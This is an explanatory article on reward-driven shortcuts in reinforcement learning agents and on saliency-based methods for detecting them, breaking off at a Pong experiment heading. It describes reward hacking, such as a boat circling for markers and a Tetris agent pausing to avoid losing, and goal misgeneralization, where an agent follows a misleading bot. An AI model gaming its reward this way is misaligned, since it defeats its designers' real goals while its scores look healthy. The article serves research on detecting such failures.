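# Reward-driven shortcuts in reinforcement learning agents, and how to detect them by tracking which inputs the agents rely on

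## What a reward-driven shortcut is and why the score can hide it

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a driving simulator or a conversation with a user. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on the screen or the text so far, and takes an action. The environment then sends back a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and a training algorithm gradually adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. An episode is one complete run, such as a single game, and the return is the total reward over an episode. Researchers usually judge an agent by plotting its average return against the number of training steps.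 They also save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, so that they can later examine the agent as it was at each stage.

An agent's return measures only how much reward it collected, so agents with similar returns can rely on quite different parts of what they observe. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared four training algorithms on four Atari games using saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the network's output. In every game, the objects an agent relied on depended strongly on the algorithm that trained it, even where scores were similar. They measured the separation between the algorithms on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) and found values between 0.80 and 0.93 across the games.

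Such differences can be harmless, but they matter when the high return comes from a shortcut strategy, meaning one that earns reward without doing the intended task, or that does the task only while some feature of training holds.

### When the reward pays for the wrong thing

Designers can seldom write a formula for exactly what they want, so they train agents on a proxy reward, which they can compute and which usually goes along with the real aim. An agent may then find behaviour that scores well on the proxy and badly on the real aim. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, list two standard examples: a racing boat that circles to collect course markers, and a Tetris player that pauses the game to avoid losing. They credit Skalse and co-authors with a formal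 definition, in which a proxy is "unhackable" relative to a true reward if raising the expected return on the proxy can never lower the expected return on the true reward.

The return curve of such an agent looks healthy because the return adds up the proxy reward. Shihab and colleagues give the sign of a shortcut as high proxy reward with low performance on the true objective, so detecting it requires measuring the true objective separately. This is often difficult, because if the true objective had been easy to measure, the designers could have used it as the reward.

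Input reliance, meaning how much an agent's output or behaviour changes when a given part of its input changes, offers a second view. An agent under a faulty reward comes to rely on whatever is rewarded, including objects that the intended task does not need. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) reports that, in simulated driving, changing only the reward coincided with a large change in what the agent attended to. With a minimal reward, 33.5% of the agent's attention fell on the GPS path it was to follow. With a fuller reward that added penalties for coming close to a collision, this fell to 16.4%, while attention to other road users was 5.6%, about 1.3 times its level under the minimal reward. (A third, basic reward gave 7.1% for the GPS path, but that average covers 3 scenarios, against 50 for the other two.) These are shares of attention over input tokens, which need not equal input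 reliance, and neither agent was necessarily taking a shortcut.

### When the reward is right and a cue is enough

An agent can learn a shortcut even when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward only for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which it did not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, and kept following it as negative rewards accumulated, even though its observations included past rewards.

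The bot was a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies reward in training but does not make an action right. Shah and colleagues explain that two settings of a network's weights can both perform well on the training data but differ on new data. Which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (its leaning towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random initial weights. Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization only for cases where the agent stays competent. When they flipped the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as an ordinary failure.

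A smaller example of theirs shows that the training data may even contain enough information to distinguish the intended goal from the other one. In a grid world, the agent earned +1 for an apple and −1 for a collision with a monster, and could pick up shields, which earned no reward but destroyed monsters on contact. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes learned to favour shields. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples as a result. Training on 100-step episodes, which include stretches without monsters, fixed the problem.

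This kind of shortcut does not affect the return during training. Measuring the true objective separately does not reveal it either, because the agent does achieve that objective under training conditions. The shortcut can show up in which inputs the agent relies on, with its actions changing a lot when the cue changes and little when the task feature does. Recognizing this pattern as a warning requires knowing beforehand which inputs should matter.

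Recent safety papers keep the same division but use "underspecification" differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one, which several goals fit equally well on the training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead uses "under-specification" for a common cause of the wrong reward. It also points out that both faults can occur in one system, when an imperfect reward produces a goal that then generalizes badly.

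### A worked example with two features

The case of the correct reward is simple enough to calculate in full. In each episode the correct action is s, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent receives two numbers: a spurious cue equal to 3s and a task feature equal to s. Choosing s earns a reward of 1, and the other action earns 0. The policy is logistic. It computes a score, the logit,

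z = w₁ × (cue) + w₂ × (task feature),

and chooses +1 with probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and −1 otherwise. Both weights start at zero, so the agent starts by guessing and succeeds half the time.

In training the cue and the task feature always agree, so the probability of the right action is p = σ(3w₁ + w₂) for either value of s. Exact gradient ascent, which averages over all cases and so has no sampling noise, moves each weight in proportion to the slope of p in that weight:

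∂p/∂w₁ = 3p(1 − p)  and  ∂p/∂w₂ = p(1 − p).

The slope for the cue is three times the slope for the task feature at every step. The weights therefore stay in the ratio 3:1, and we can write them as 3u and u, with u growing from zero. The cue contributes 3 × 3u = 9u to the logit, and the task feature contributes u. A cue three times as large has nine times the influence because its size both speeds up the growth of its weight and multiplies that weight. The cue supplies 90% of the logit, and training success p = σ(10u) approaches 100% as u grows.

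Now suppose the cue is +3 or −3 at random, independently of s. When the cue agrees with s, the logit is 10u in the right direction. When it disagrees, the cue contributes 9u in the wrong direction and s contributes u in the right direction, so the logit is 8u in the wrong direction. The logit always has the same sign as the cue. Average success is ½[σ(10u) + σ(−8u)], which tends to 50% as u grows.

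| Success in training | Logit from cue | Logit from task feature | Cue's share | Success with an independent cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 0.99 | 0.11 | 90% | 52.2% |
| 90% | 1.98 | 0.22 | 90% | 52.4% |
| 99% | 4.14 | 0.46 | 90% | 50.7% |
| 99.9% | 6.22 | 0.69 | 90% | 50.1% |

Training success rises from about 50% to nearly 100%, while the last column stays close to 50%. Almost all of the improvement that the return curve would show came from relying on the cue.

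The cue's absolute contribution grows more than sixfold between the first row and the last, but its share stays at 90% from the first step to the last. (At zero weights the share is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.) Someone who plotted only the share would see a flat line and might conclude that the agent's reliance had not changed, so both quantities need to be plotted.

The result of a test also depends on how we change the cue. Suppose that, at 99% training success, we set the cue to zero instead of randomizing it. Only the task feature's 0.46 then remains in the logit, so the agent succeeds 61% of the time when it samples its actions. If it always took the more probable action, it would make no mistakes. The policy has learned to use the task feature, but the cue outweighs it whenever the two conflict.

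### Why easy features come first

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a similar problem in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with correct labels. One input determined the label exactly. A second input was "easy" only in the sense that it was ten times larger, and it agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples. The other 298 inputs were noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly. On test data where the large input agreed with the label only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy was below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training set.

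So a model can rely on an imperfect cue even when a perfectly predictive feature is available. Puli and colleagues explain this for linear models by proving that ordinary training favours the smallest weights that still classify every example with some margin to spare. A cue with large input values needs only a small weight, and the model fits the exceptions by memorising their noise. They also prove that, with fewer inputs than examples, a linear model that classifies every training example by the same margin must rely on the perfectly predictive feature alone. Since the data are the same in both cases, much of the reliance on the cue comes from the training objective.

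Neural networks can also learn a shortcut before the intended feature. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained classifiers to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5, using coloured images in which the colour matched the label 90% of the time. The networks learned colour quickly at first, and the digit became dominant only later. The paper's theory predicts that networks learn the features with the most variation first, and colour accounted for 25.4% of the variation in the raw images, compared with 16.6% for the digit class.

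Li and colleagues model each training example as a player in a game. Each player pushes the weights towards either the shortcut feature or the core feature (the one that actually determines the label), and its payoff is the fall in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread. Under their assumptions, which include separate sub-networks for the two features, computing each update from the whole training set leads every player to the shortcut, while updates from small random batches can lead every player to the core feature. Their experiment found a small difference in the same direction, with test accuracy of 97.1% for full batches and 98.1% for small ones. Colour alone would give 90%, so both networks must have used the digits too. They also warn that a shortcut trained heavily early on becomes very hard to reverse.

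All of this concerns supervised classifiers, and Li and colleagues leave open whether their analysis applies to other kinds of learning. A reinforcement learning agent differs in at least one important way, because its own actions determine the data it gets.

There is direct evidence that agents prefer easy features. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which agents in a simulated room had to pick the odd one out among several objects. In training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agents could use any of the three. At test, a different object was unique in each respect, and the agents tended to choose by colour, which the researchers describe as the simplest feature. When agents also had to predict short verbal explanations that mentioned only shape, or only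 texture, they chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, even though the reward was unchanged. There were only three training runs per condition, but the effect is large.

### Why the shortcut stays

Once a cue earns an agent nearly all the available reward, training does little to stop the agent relying on it. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the supervised version of this problem. When a network learns one feature faster than the rest, it soon classifies the examples containing that feature correctly. Those examples then contribute little gradient, so the network doesn't get the signal it needs to learn the other features. In one demonstration, shifting the data points slightly made two classes separable along a single axis, and the network then ignored the other axis. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual regularisation methods did not change that.

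The worked example behaves in the same way. The factor p(1 − p) in both slopes falls from 0.25 at the start to 0.0099 at 99% success, about a twenty-fifth as large. The gradient's components stay in the ratio 3:1, so further training under the same conditions would never lower the cue's share.

A few episodes with a misleading cue do less to correct a reinforcement learning agent than one would expect. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that, for models that choose their outputs by a softmax (the logistic policy is the two-action case), the expected gradient for an input is close to zero whenever the reward varies little across the model's own attempts. This holds whether nearly all of those attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

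When the agent has reached 99% training success, its probability p of choosing the right action in an episode where the cue points the wrong way is about 2.5%. A classifier with the same p, trained on labels with the usual log loss, would receive a strong correction, proportional to 1 − p, or 0.975. The agent's expected correction is proportional to p(1 − p), or 0.024, which is about forty times weaker. This is because the agent tries the right action in only about one such episode in forty, and in the others it doesn't receive the reward it would learn from.

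## How reliance on inputs is measured and followed through training

In the two-feature example, we could read the agent's reliance on the cue directly from its weights. We can't do that as simply with an Atari agent. The agents that Beylier and colleagues trained take in the last four frames of the game at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Three convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters across the picture) and a layer of 512 units process these numbers before the output layer. A saliency map estimates how much each number matters, but the main methods define "matters" in different ways.

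### Gradient maps and SmoothGrad

The simplest map is the gradient of one output of the network, y, with respect to every input:

S(x) = ∂y/∂x

Here x is the observation, and y might be the logit of the chosen action. A large gradient at a pixel means a tiny change there would change y a lot. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all pixels.

The two-feature agent has the logit z = 3u × (cue) + u × (task feature), so its gradient is 3u for the cue and u for the task feature. By this measure the cue's share is 75%, although it supplies 90% of the logit, because the gradient doesn't account for the cue's larger value. Multiplying each gradient by the current value of its input gives 9u and u, so the cue's share becomes 90%.

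Measured reliance also depends on which output we differentiate. If we use the probability p of the right action instead of the logit, the slope for the cue becomes 3u × p(1 − p). This slope is 0.062 at 75% training success and 0.002 at 99.9%. A reliance curve built from probabilities would therefore fall by a factor of thirty between these points, even though the weight on the cue kept growing.

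Gradient maps of deep networks are also noisy, because the slope can jump when a small change in the input switches a unit on or off. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over N copies of the input with random noise added:

S(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂y/∂x evaluated at x + gᵢ, where each gᵢ is drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ².

Beylier and colleagues used 20 copies and σ = 0.1. For a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so SmoothGrad and the plain gradient give exactly the same result.

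### Blurring part of the picture

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, object that a gradient can describe changes to the picture that have no physical meaning. They preferred to remove information from one place and measure the effect. Covering the place with a grey square would do this, but the square adds an edge and a colour of its own, and the network may react to those. So they used a blur, in four steps:

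1. Blur the whole current frame I to get a second picture, A.
2. Make a mask M, a soft round spot centred on pixel (i, j) that fades out over several pixels (its variance is 25).
3. Mix the two pictures: Φ = I × (1 − M) + A × M, pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame with a blurred patch around (i, j).
4. Run the network on both versions and compare the logits of all the actions: S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(original) − π(blurred)‖².

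They repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, for a total of 256 positions on each 80 by 80 frame. Doing the same calculation with the agent's estimate of future reward instead of the logits gives a second map. If the patch covers the ball in Pong, the blur spreads out the ball's pixels, and the score at that position measures how much the policy depends on knowing exactly where the ball is.

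Changing the input and measuring the change in the output comes closest to the definition of input reliance, but this method can miss some cues. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the current frame, so the agent could still use anything it had already picked up from earlier frames. Blurring the middle of a large, evenly coloured area also changes nothing, so the method would detect reliance on such an area only at its edges.

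They also tried the method on agents with a planted shortcut. They added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame to encode the action a strong expert agent favoured, then trained new agents on these frames. They report that the maps helped non-experts detect agents that earned high rewards for the wrong reasons.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the value of the output and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, then among the neurons below those, and so on down to the pixels. The general rule is

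Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ) Rⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer and qᵢⱼ is the claim that neuron i in the lower layer has on it. The fractions for each upper neuron add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Versions of LRP differ in how they divide a neuron's relevance among its inputs. Suppose that a neuron has relevance 6 and that three inputs contribute +4, +2 and −3 to its activation. The αβ-rule divides the relevance among the positive contributions and, separately, among the negative ones, in proportion to their size. It then multiplies the positive inputs' shares by α and the negative inputs' shares by −β. With α = 1 and β = 0, the three inputs receive 4, 2 and 0, so an input that lowers the activation receives no relevance. With α = 2 and β = 1, they receive 8, 4 and −6, which also add up to 6.

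Beylier and colleagues used α = 1, β = 0 for their games and α = 2, β = 1 for a simulated arm, whose inputs can be negative. In the first layer of every network, they instead used the w²-rule, which distributes a neuron's relevance over its inputs in proportion to the squared weights. Because this rule ignores pixel values, a first-layer neuron spreads its relevance over its patch of pixels in the same proportions whatever the patch contains, and some relevance can end up on the background or a neighbouring object.

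### Shapley values and the agent's performance

An input can affect an agent's actions without affecting its performance. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of an agent at a junction where the left and right routes are equally short. The agent turns left if there is a road sign and right otherwise. A saliency map of the action would correctly give the sign a large value, but the sign contributes nothing to the agent's performance.

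Their method uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. The features of the observation are the players, and v(C) is what the agent achieves when it can observe only the features in the set C. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i added) − v(C) ],

where n is the number of features and C runs over all the sets that lack i. This is the average gain from adding feature i, taken over every order in which we could add the features one by one.

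The result then depends on the choice of v. Earlier work used the agent's action or its own prediction of future reward. To explain performance, Beechey and colleagues set v(C) to the expected return when the features outside C are missing in one particular state and the agent observes all features in every other state. A global version removes the features outside C in every state. Where features are missing, they average the agent's policy over all states that have the same values for the remaining features, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it.

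*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates behaviour, outcomes and predictions as three things to explain. In a small grid world, an input can affect an agent's prediction of its return without affecting its performance. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal row gives 10, and going north is always best. The return is 8 from either of the two starting squares, which are in the bottom row, and 9 from the squares above them. An agent that could not observe its position would predict the average, 8.5, and observing that it is in the bottom row lowers the prediction to 8. The vertical coordinate therefore has a Shapley value of −0.5 for the prediction there. Its value for performance is 0, because the agent goes north whether or not it can observe its row.

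Whether Shapley values reveal a shortcut can depend on how missing features are filled in. In the two-feature agent with 99% training success, the cue and the task feature always agree. If we average over states that occur in training, the agent succeeds 50% of the time with neither feature and 99% with either one, since each reveals the other. The Shapley values split the gain evenly, at 24.5 percentage points each, which hides the shortcut. If we fill in a missing feature at random, independently of the other, the cue gets 48.3 points and the task feature 0.7. Beechey and colleagues criticise independent filling because it creates observations that never occur. They are right if we want to explain performance under training conditions, but the cue and the task feature disagree only in those impossible observations.

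An exact calculation over thousands of pixels is also infeasible, because n features form 2ⁿ possible sets.

### From pixels to objects

Beylier and colleagues turn saliency maps into a short list of numbers, one per object, which they call the hierarchical attention profile or h-profile. ("Attention" here has nothing to do with the attention layers of a transformer.) They compute it as follows:

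1. Label the objects. For the Atari games they took the positions of moving objects from the console's memory and marked static objects by hand-set positions.
2. Collect 50 observations in which every labelled object is present and none overlap. They drew these from the play of both untrained and trained agents.
3. For each observation, propagate the output's relevance back to the last hidden layer (the penultimate layer of the network), and keep the smallest set of neurons that carries at least 90% of it.
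4. Give one of these neurons a relevance of 1 and the rest 0, and propagate down to the pixels. Do this for each kept neuron in turn.
5. Sum each neuron's pixel relevance over each object, multiply by the neuron's own relevance from step 3, and add up the results for all kept neurons.
6. Average over the 50 observations.

As a formula, the profile value of object o is

h(o) = (1/|X|) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) × [ Σ R⁽ᵏ⁾ₚ(x) over the pixels p in o ],

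where X is the set of observations, k runs over the kept neurons, Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k, and R⁽ᵏ⁾ₚ is the relevance that pixel p receives from it. Repeating the calculation at every checkpoint gives the reliance curve, or attention trajectory in their terms.

Here is the calculation for a single observation, with invented numbers. The game has a ball, a paddle and a score display. After 1 million steps, four neurons in the last hidden layer have relevance 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5. The first two carry 80% of the total and the first three carry 95%, so we keep three. Propagating each one to the pixels gives these shares:

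| Neuron (relevance) | Ball | Paddle | Score | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (5) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B (3) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C (1.5) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The value for the ball is 5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 2.5. The same calculation gives 1.4 for the paddle, 3.4 for the score and 2.2 for the background.

After 5 million steps, the neurons have relevance 12, 5, 2 and 1, and we again keep three. Their shares are now 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 for the ball; 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 for the paddle; and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for the score. Each neuron's remaining 0.2 is for the background.

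| Object | Value at 1 million | Share of labelled objects | Value at 5 million | Share of labelled objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball | 2.5 | 34% | 7.4 | 49% |
| Paddle | 1.4 | 19% | 4.8 | 32% |
| Score | 3.4 | 47% | 3.0 | 20% |

The relevance of the score display has hardly changed in absolute terms, while the relevance of the ball and the paddle has grown. The display's share has therefore fallen, so a plot of shares, which is how Beylier and colleagues present their curves, would make it look as if the agent were giving up on the display.

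### Following the profile through training

Using the same 50 observations at every checkpoint prevents the profile from shifting merely because a better agent reaches new situations. Beylier and colleagues compared this method in Breakout with using each checkpoint's own observations and found the same overall course, although the height of some peaks differed for two of the four algorithms. The number of observations affected the exact values, but the pattern held even with few of them.

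A fixed set of observations may lack the situations in which a shortcut shows. Shah and colleagues' agent, for example, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. If every observation in the set had to contain every labelled object, the set would include no such moments.

The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date the start of a shortcut. Greydanus and colleagues compared agents ten million frames apart, so they could date a change in saliency no more precisely than that. They described the changes by eye. In Breakout, saliency was scattered at first and later settled on the ball, the paddle and the corner of the wall where strong agents dig a tunnel.

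Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, followed five agents through a million training steps on CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. Three were curiosity-driven, receiving extra reward for situations they predicted badly. Pandev made saliency maps at five checkpoints with LRP and with Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, and proposed two summary measures. "Attention diversity" measures how widely saliency spreads over the picture, and "attention change rate" measures how fast it shifts over time. The curiosity-driven agents' maps were broader and changed more. Coverage was 37.6% for one of these agents and 28.1% for DQN, a standard algorithm that learns to predict the reward of each action.

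These measures track changes in the map without identifying anything in it, so they could show that an agent's reliance had moved but not whether it had moved to a spurious cue. DQN's return stayed low and flat throughout, so its map may be narrow only because it never learned the game. The study covers one environment and includes no intervention test.

### The five parts of the framework

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, concluded that the explanations researchers draw from saliency maps are often unfalsifiable. Beylier and colleagues, partly in response, built a framework in which the profile is only one of five parts.

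| Part | What the researchers do | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantification | Sum saliency over labelled objects | Replace impressions of a heatmap with numbers that can contradict a hypothesis |
| Comparison across conditions | Change the algorithm, the reward or the environment and compare profiles | Isolate what shapes reliance, while any bias towards large or bright objects affects both groups |
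| Behavioural grounding | Alter the game and measure what the agent does | Find out whether the agent uses the objects with high saliency |
| Longitudinal analysis | Compute profiles throughout training on fixed inputs | Catch passing phases, and separate the effects of learning from those of the picture |
| Comparison across saliency methods | Repeat the analysis with gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps | Check that a result does not hinge on one method, since nobody knows the correct map |

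To compare groups of agents, they used a test called ANOSIM, short for analysis of similarities. Each agent's profile is a list of numbers, so we can compute the distance between any two agents. The test ranks all these distances from smallest to largest and compares the average rank of pairs from different groups with that of pairs from the same group:

R = (average rank between groups − average rank within groups) / (M/2),

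where M is the number of pairs. Take two algorithms with two agents each, which makes six pairs. If the two same-algorithm pairs are the closest, they have ranks 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5. The other four have ranks 3 to 6, with an average of 4.5. Then R = (4.5 − 1.5)/3 = 1, complete separation. If the grouping made no difference, R would be near 0. This is the scale behind the values of 0.80 to 0.93 for the Atari games, each of which rests on 40 agents and so on 780 pairs.

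R depends only on ranks, so it can reach 1 even when two groups differ slightly on every object, as long as agents within each group differ even less from one another. The profiles themselves are needed to judge whether a difference is large enough to matter.

For the p-value, the test shuffles the group labels at random many times and counts how often the shuffled R is at least as large as the real one:

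p = (1 + number of such shuffles) / (1 + number of shuffles).

Beylier and colleagues used 99 shuffles and report p = 0.01 for every game, which is the smallest p-value that 99 shuffles can produce. (Their figure captions give p < 0.01, which is impossible with 99 shuffles.) So no shuffle matched the real grouping, but the p-values don't show how much stronger the evidence might be, or whether it is stronger in one game than in another.

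### What the labels leave out

A profile contains only the objects that someone thought to label. In the invented example, the background received 3.8 units of relevance at 5 million steps, more than the score display. If all of that relevance had gone to one unlabelled cue, the shares in the table would be the same. This is a serious gap for a method meant to find unintended strategies, because designers don't expect the cues involved. Reporting the background as another object would at least show that the profile was leaving some relevance out.

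The labels also need to be accurate. In a simulated task of parking a remote-controlled car, Beylier and colleagues divided the picture at four levels of detail, from four objects up to every separate shape, and deliberately introduced labelling errors. With coarse labels, leaving out an object distorted the profile most, but with the finest labels, swapping labels distorted it more. They tested only one trained agent this way. They add that relations such as distance and speed, which a good player needs in many games, are hard to label at all.

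Object size also affects the result. In a variant of Pong with a ball twice the normal size, the profile showed substantially more attention to the ball than in the normal game, even before training. An untrained agent has learned nothing about balls, so at least part of a profile's level reflects how much of the picture an object fills.

Gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps all placed more than 60% of their saliency on the background, averaged over 50 agents in each version of a custom Pong game. LRP placed the most on the labelled objects, which the researchers take as support for choosing it as the main method. This support is weaker than it looks, because a map that simply traced outlines would also concentrate on objects, just as a faithful map would if the agents used only objects. Saliency on an empty patch need not be an error either, since a gradient there measures how the network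 would react if something appeared. For the other three methods, a profile of the labelled objects leaves out more than 60% of the saliency.

### Do the maps depend on what the agent learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the saliency map after each step. A map that stays the same after this cannot explain what the network learned. In the second, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared the maps with those of normally trained networks.

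Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps both changed clearly in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map however many layers were randomised. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no training. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave an intermediate result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised, because the outline came from the input image, and a person judging by eye could easily have missed the change.

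Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP with α = 1 and β = 0. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested it in *When Explanations Lie*, and it failed. They computed a deep image classifier's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture, and the two were nearly identical. The equivalent in a game would be an agent whose map for "move up" matched its map for "move down".

They trace the failure to the missing negative values. With β = 0, each layer divides relevance according to a table of fractions that are all zero or positive, and multiplying many such tables together tends to make the result depend less on the starting point. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left neuron, the split is 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two and 50.4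 to 49.6 after three. Starting on the right reverses these figures, so after three layers the two starting points give almost the same result. The upper layers, which determine the network's decision, then have little influence on the map apart from its overall scale.

The objection applies to every rule that Beylier and colleagues used. Sixt and colleagues prove the result for α = 1, β = 0, and their theorem extends to the w²-rule, which also produces only non-negative values. They have no proof for α = 2, β = 1, but the maps also converged in their experiments. They found almost complete convergence even in a shallow network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, only one convolutional layer more than the Atari agents have.

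It is harder to say how strongly this convergence affects an h-profile. In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues measured convergence separately at each location in the picture. Their result shows that upper layers lose their influence on which details stand out at a given spot, but they might still affect how relevance is divided between spots, which is what a profile of objects records. In the deeper image classifier, whole maps barely changed when they randomised the upper layers, so this effect was small there too. For the Atari agents, one could settle the question by randomising the output layer of a trained agent and recomputing its profile. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) describes this kind of check on game-playing agents, but for maps made by perturbation.

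*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that LRP with α = 1, β = 0 is insensitive to randomised weights, but argues that its maps are still reliable in tests that hide parts of the picture. A map could therefore point to the right region but not help explain why the network preferred one output to another.

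### How far the reply goes

Beylier and colleagues know of the objection from Adebayo and colleagues, and they respond to it with three parts of their framework. One is the use of the same 50 observations throughout training. Any change in the profile must then come from the weights, which rules out a map that merely traces edges. But the change could come from the lower layers alone. Training alters the first filters too, so a map that did not depend on the output layer at all would still change.

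When two groups of agents have different profiles on identical pictures, the size and brightness of the objects can't explain the difference, so the groups must have learned different weights somewhere in the network. This argument doesn't hold when the pictures differ between conditions, as they do when the ball doubles in size.

Replication with other methods is the strongest check, because gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps do not have the convergence problem that Sixt and colleagues describe. With five agents per algorithm, these methods reproduced the differences between algorithms in Breakout and Space Invaders, and broadly the same changes through training. The measured amounts differed, however. For example, SmoothGrad showed two of the algorithms attending more to Breakout's bricks than the other methods did. Whether reliance rises or falls during training is therefore a more trustworthy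 result than the amount measured.

However, Beylier and colleagues applied the three other methods to the agent's last hidden layer rather than to its output. These maps therefore measure which pixels change the information available for choosing an action, some of which the agent may never act on. Their version of LRP does include the output layer, but handles it with the rule that Sixt and colleagues found unreliable.

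The framework includes a behavioural test because a profile alone cannot establish that an agent uses a feature. The test changes the suspected cue but leaves the task intact, for example by recolouring an object, moving a button or, for a model that takes video as input, shuffling the frames. If the agent's return or choices then change as predicted from the profile, the convergence problem no longer matters for that cue.

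## Two-ball Pong: the reward decides which ball the agent plays

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and a player wins a point when the ball gets past the other's paddle. Beylier and colleagues wrote three versions of the game to find out how the reward shapes what an agent relies on. The agent controls one paddle and a simple program controls the other.

Baseline Pong has one ball, the main ball, which decides points in every version of the game. Distractor Pong adds an extra ball that gives no reward. In Dual Pong, the extra ball gives a reward of +1 each time the agent hits it and −1 each time it gets past the agent. A game normally ends when either side reaches 21 points, but in Dual Pong the agent needs 41, according to *Revealing the learning process in reinforcement learning agents through attention-oriented metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024), an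 earlier paper on the same experiment.

### What each ball is worth

When the agent hits the main ball, it gets +1 only if the opponent then misses. The opponent's program keeps its paddle level with the main ball. Paddles and balls both move vertically at two pixels per frame, so an opponent that has lined up with the ball can stay level with it. Hitting the extra ball in Dual Pong gives a reward immediately, and the opponent can't interfere because that ball passes straight through its paddle.

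The agent often has to choose between the two balls. Both start in the middle of the screen and move towards the same side, one upwards and one downwards. They travel four pixels sideways for every two pixels up or down, so after crossing half of the 84-pixel screen they are about 40 pixels apart, too far for one paddle to cover.

Suppose that the agent wins a fraction p of the rallies in which it returns the main ball from this position. Suppose also that a missed extra ball stays out of play until the next start, which comes when the main ball gets past a paddle. The expected reward for the rest of the round is then:

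| Ball the agent plays | Distractor Pong | Dual Pong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main | p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 | −1 + (2p − 1) = 2p − 2 |
| Extra | −1 | +1 − 1 = 0 |

If the agent wins a fraction p of its rallies, playing the main ball gives an expected reward 2p higher than playing the extra ball in Distractor Pong, but 2 − 2p lower in Dual Pong. For an agent that wins 90% of its rallies, the expected reward in Distractor Pong is 0.8 with the main ball and −1 with the extra ball. In Dual Pong, it is −0.2 with the main ball and 0 with the extra ball. The training algorithm discounts rewards by 1% for each step of delay, and points won with the main ball come later, so discounting shifts the advantage slightly towards the extra ball.

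This calculation ignores how losing a point affects the rest of the game. Letting the main ball past gives the opponent a point, and at 21 points the game ends and the agent can't earn any more reward. For an agent that wins nearly all its rallies, 2 − 2p is small, and the loss of future reward could cancel it. We should therefore expect a clear preference for the main ball in Distractor Pong and a weaker, more variable preference for the extra ball in Dual Pong.

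### The order in which attention moved

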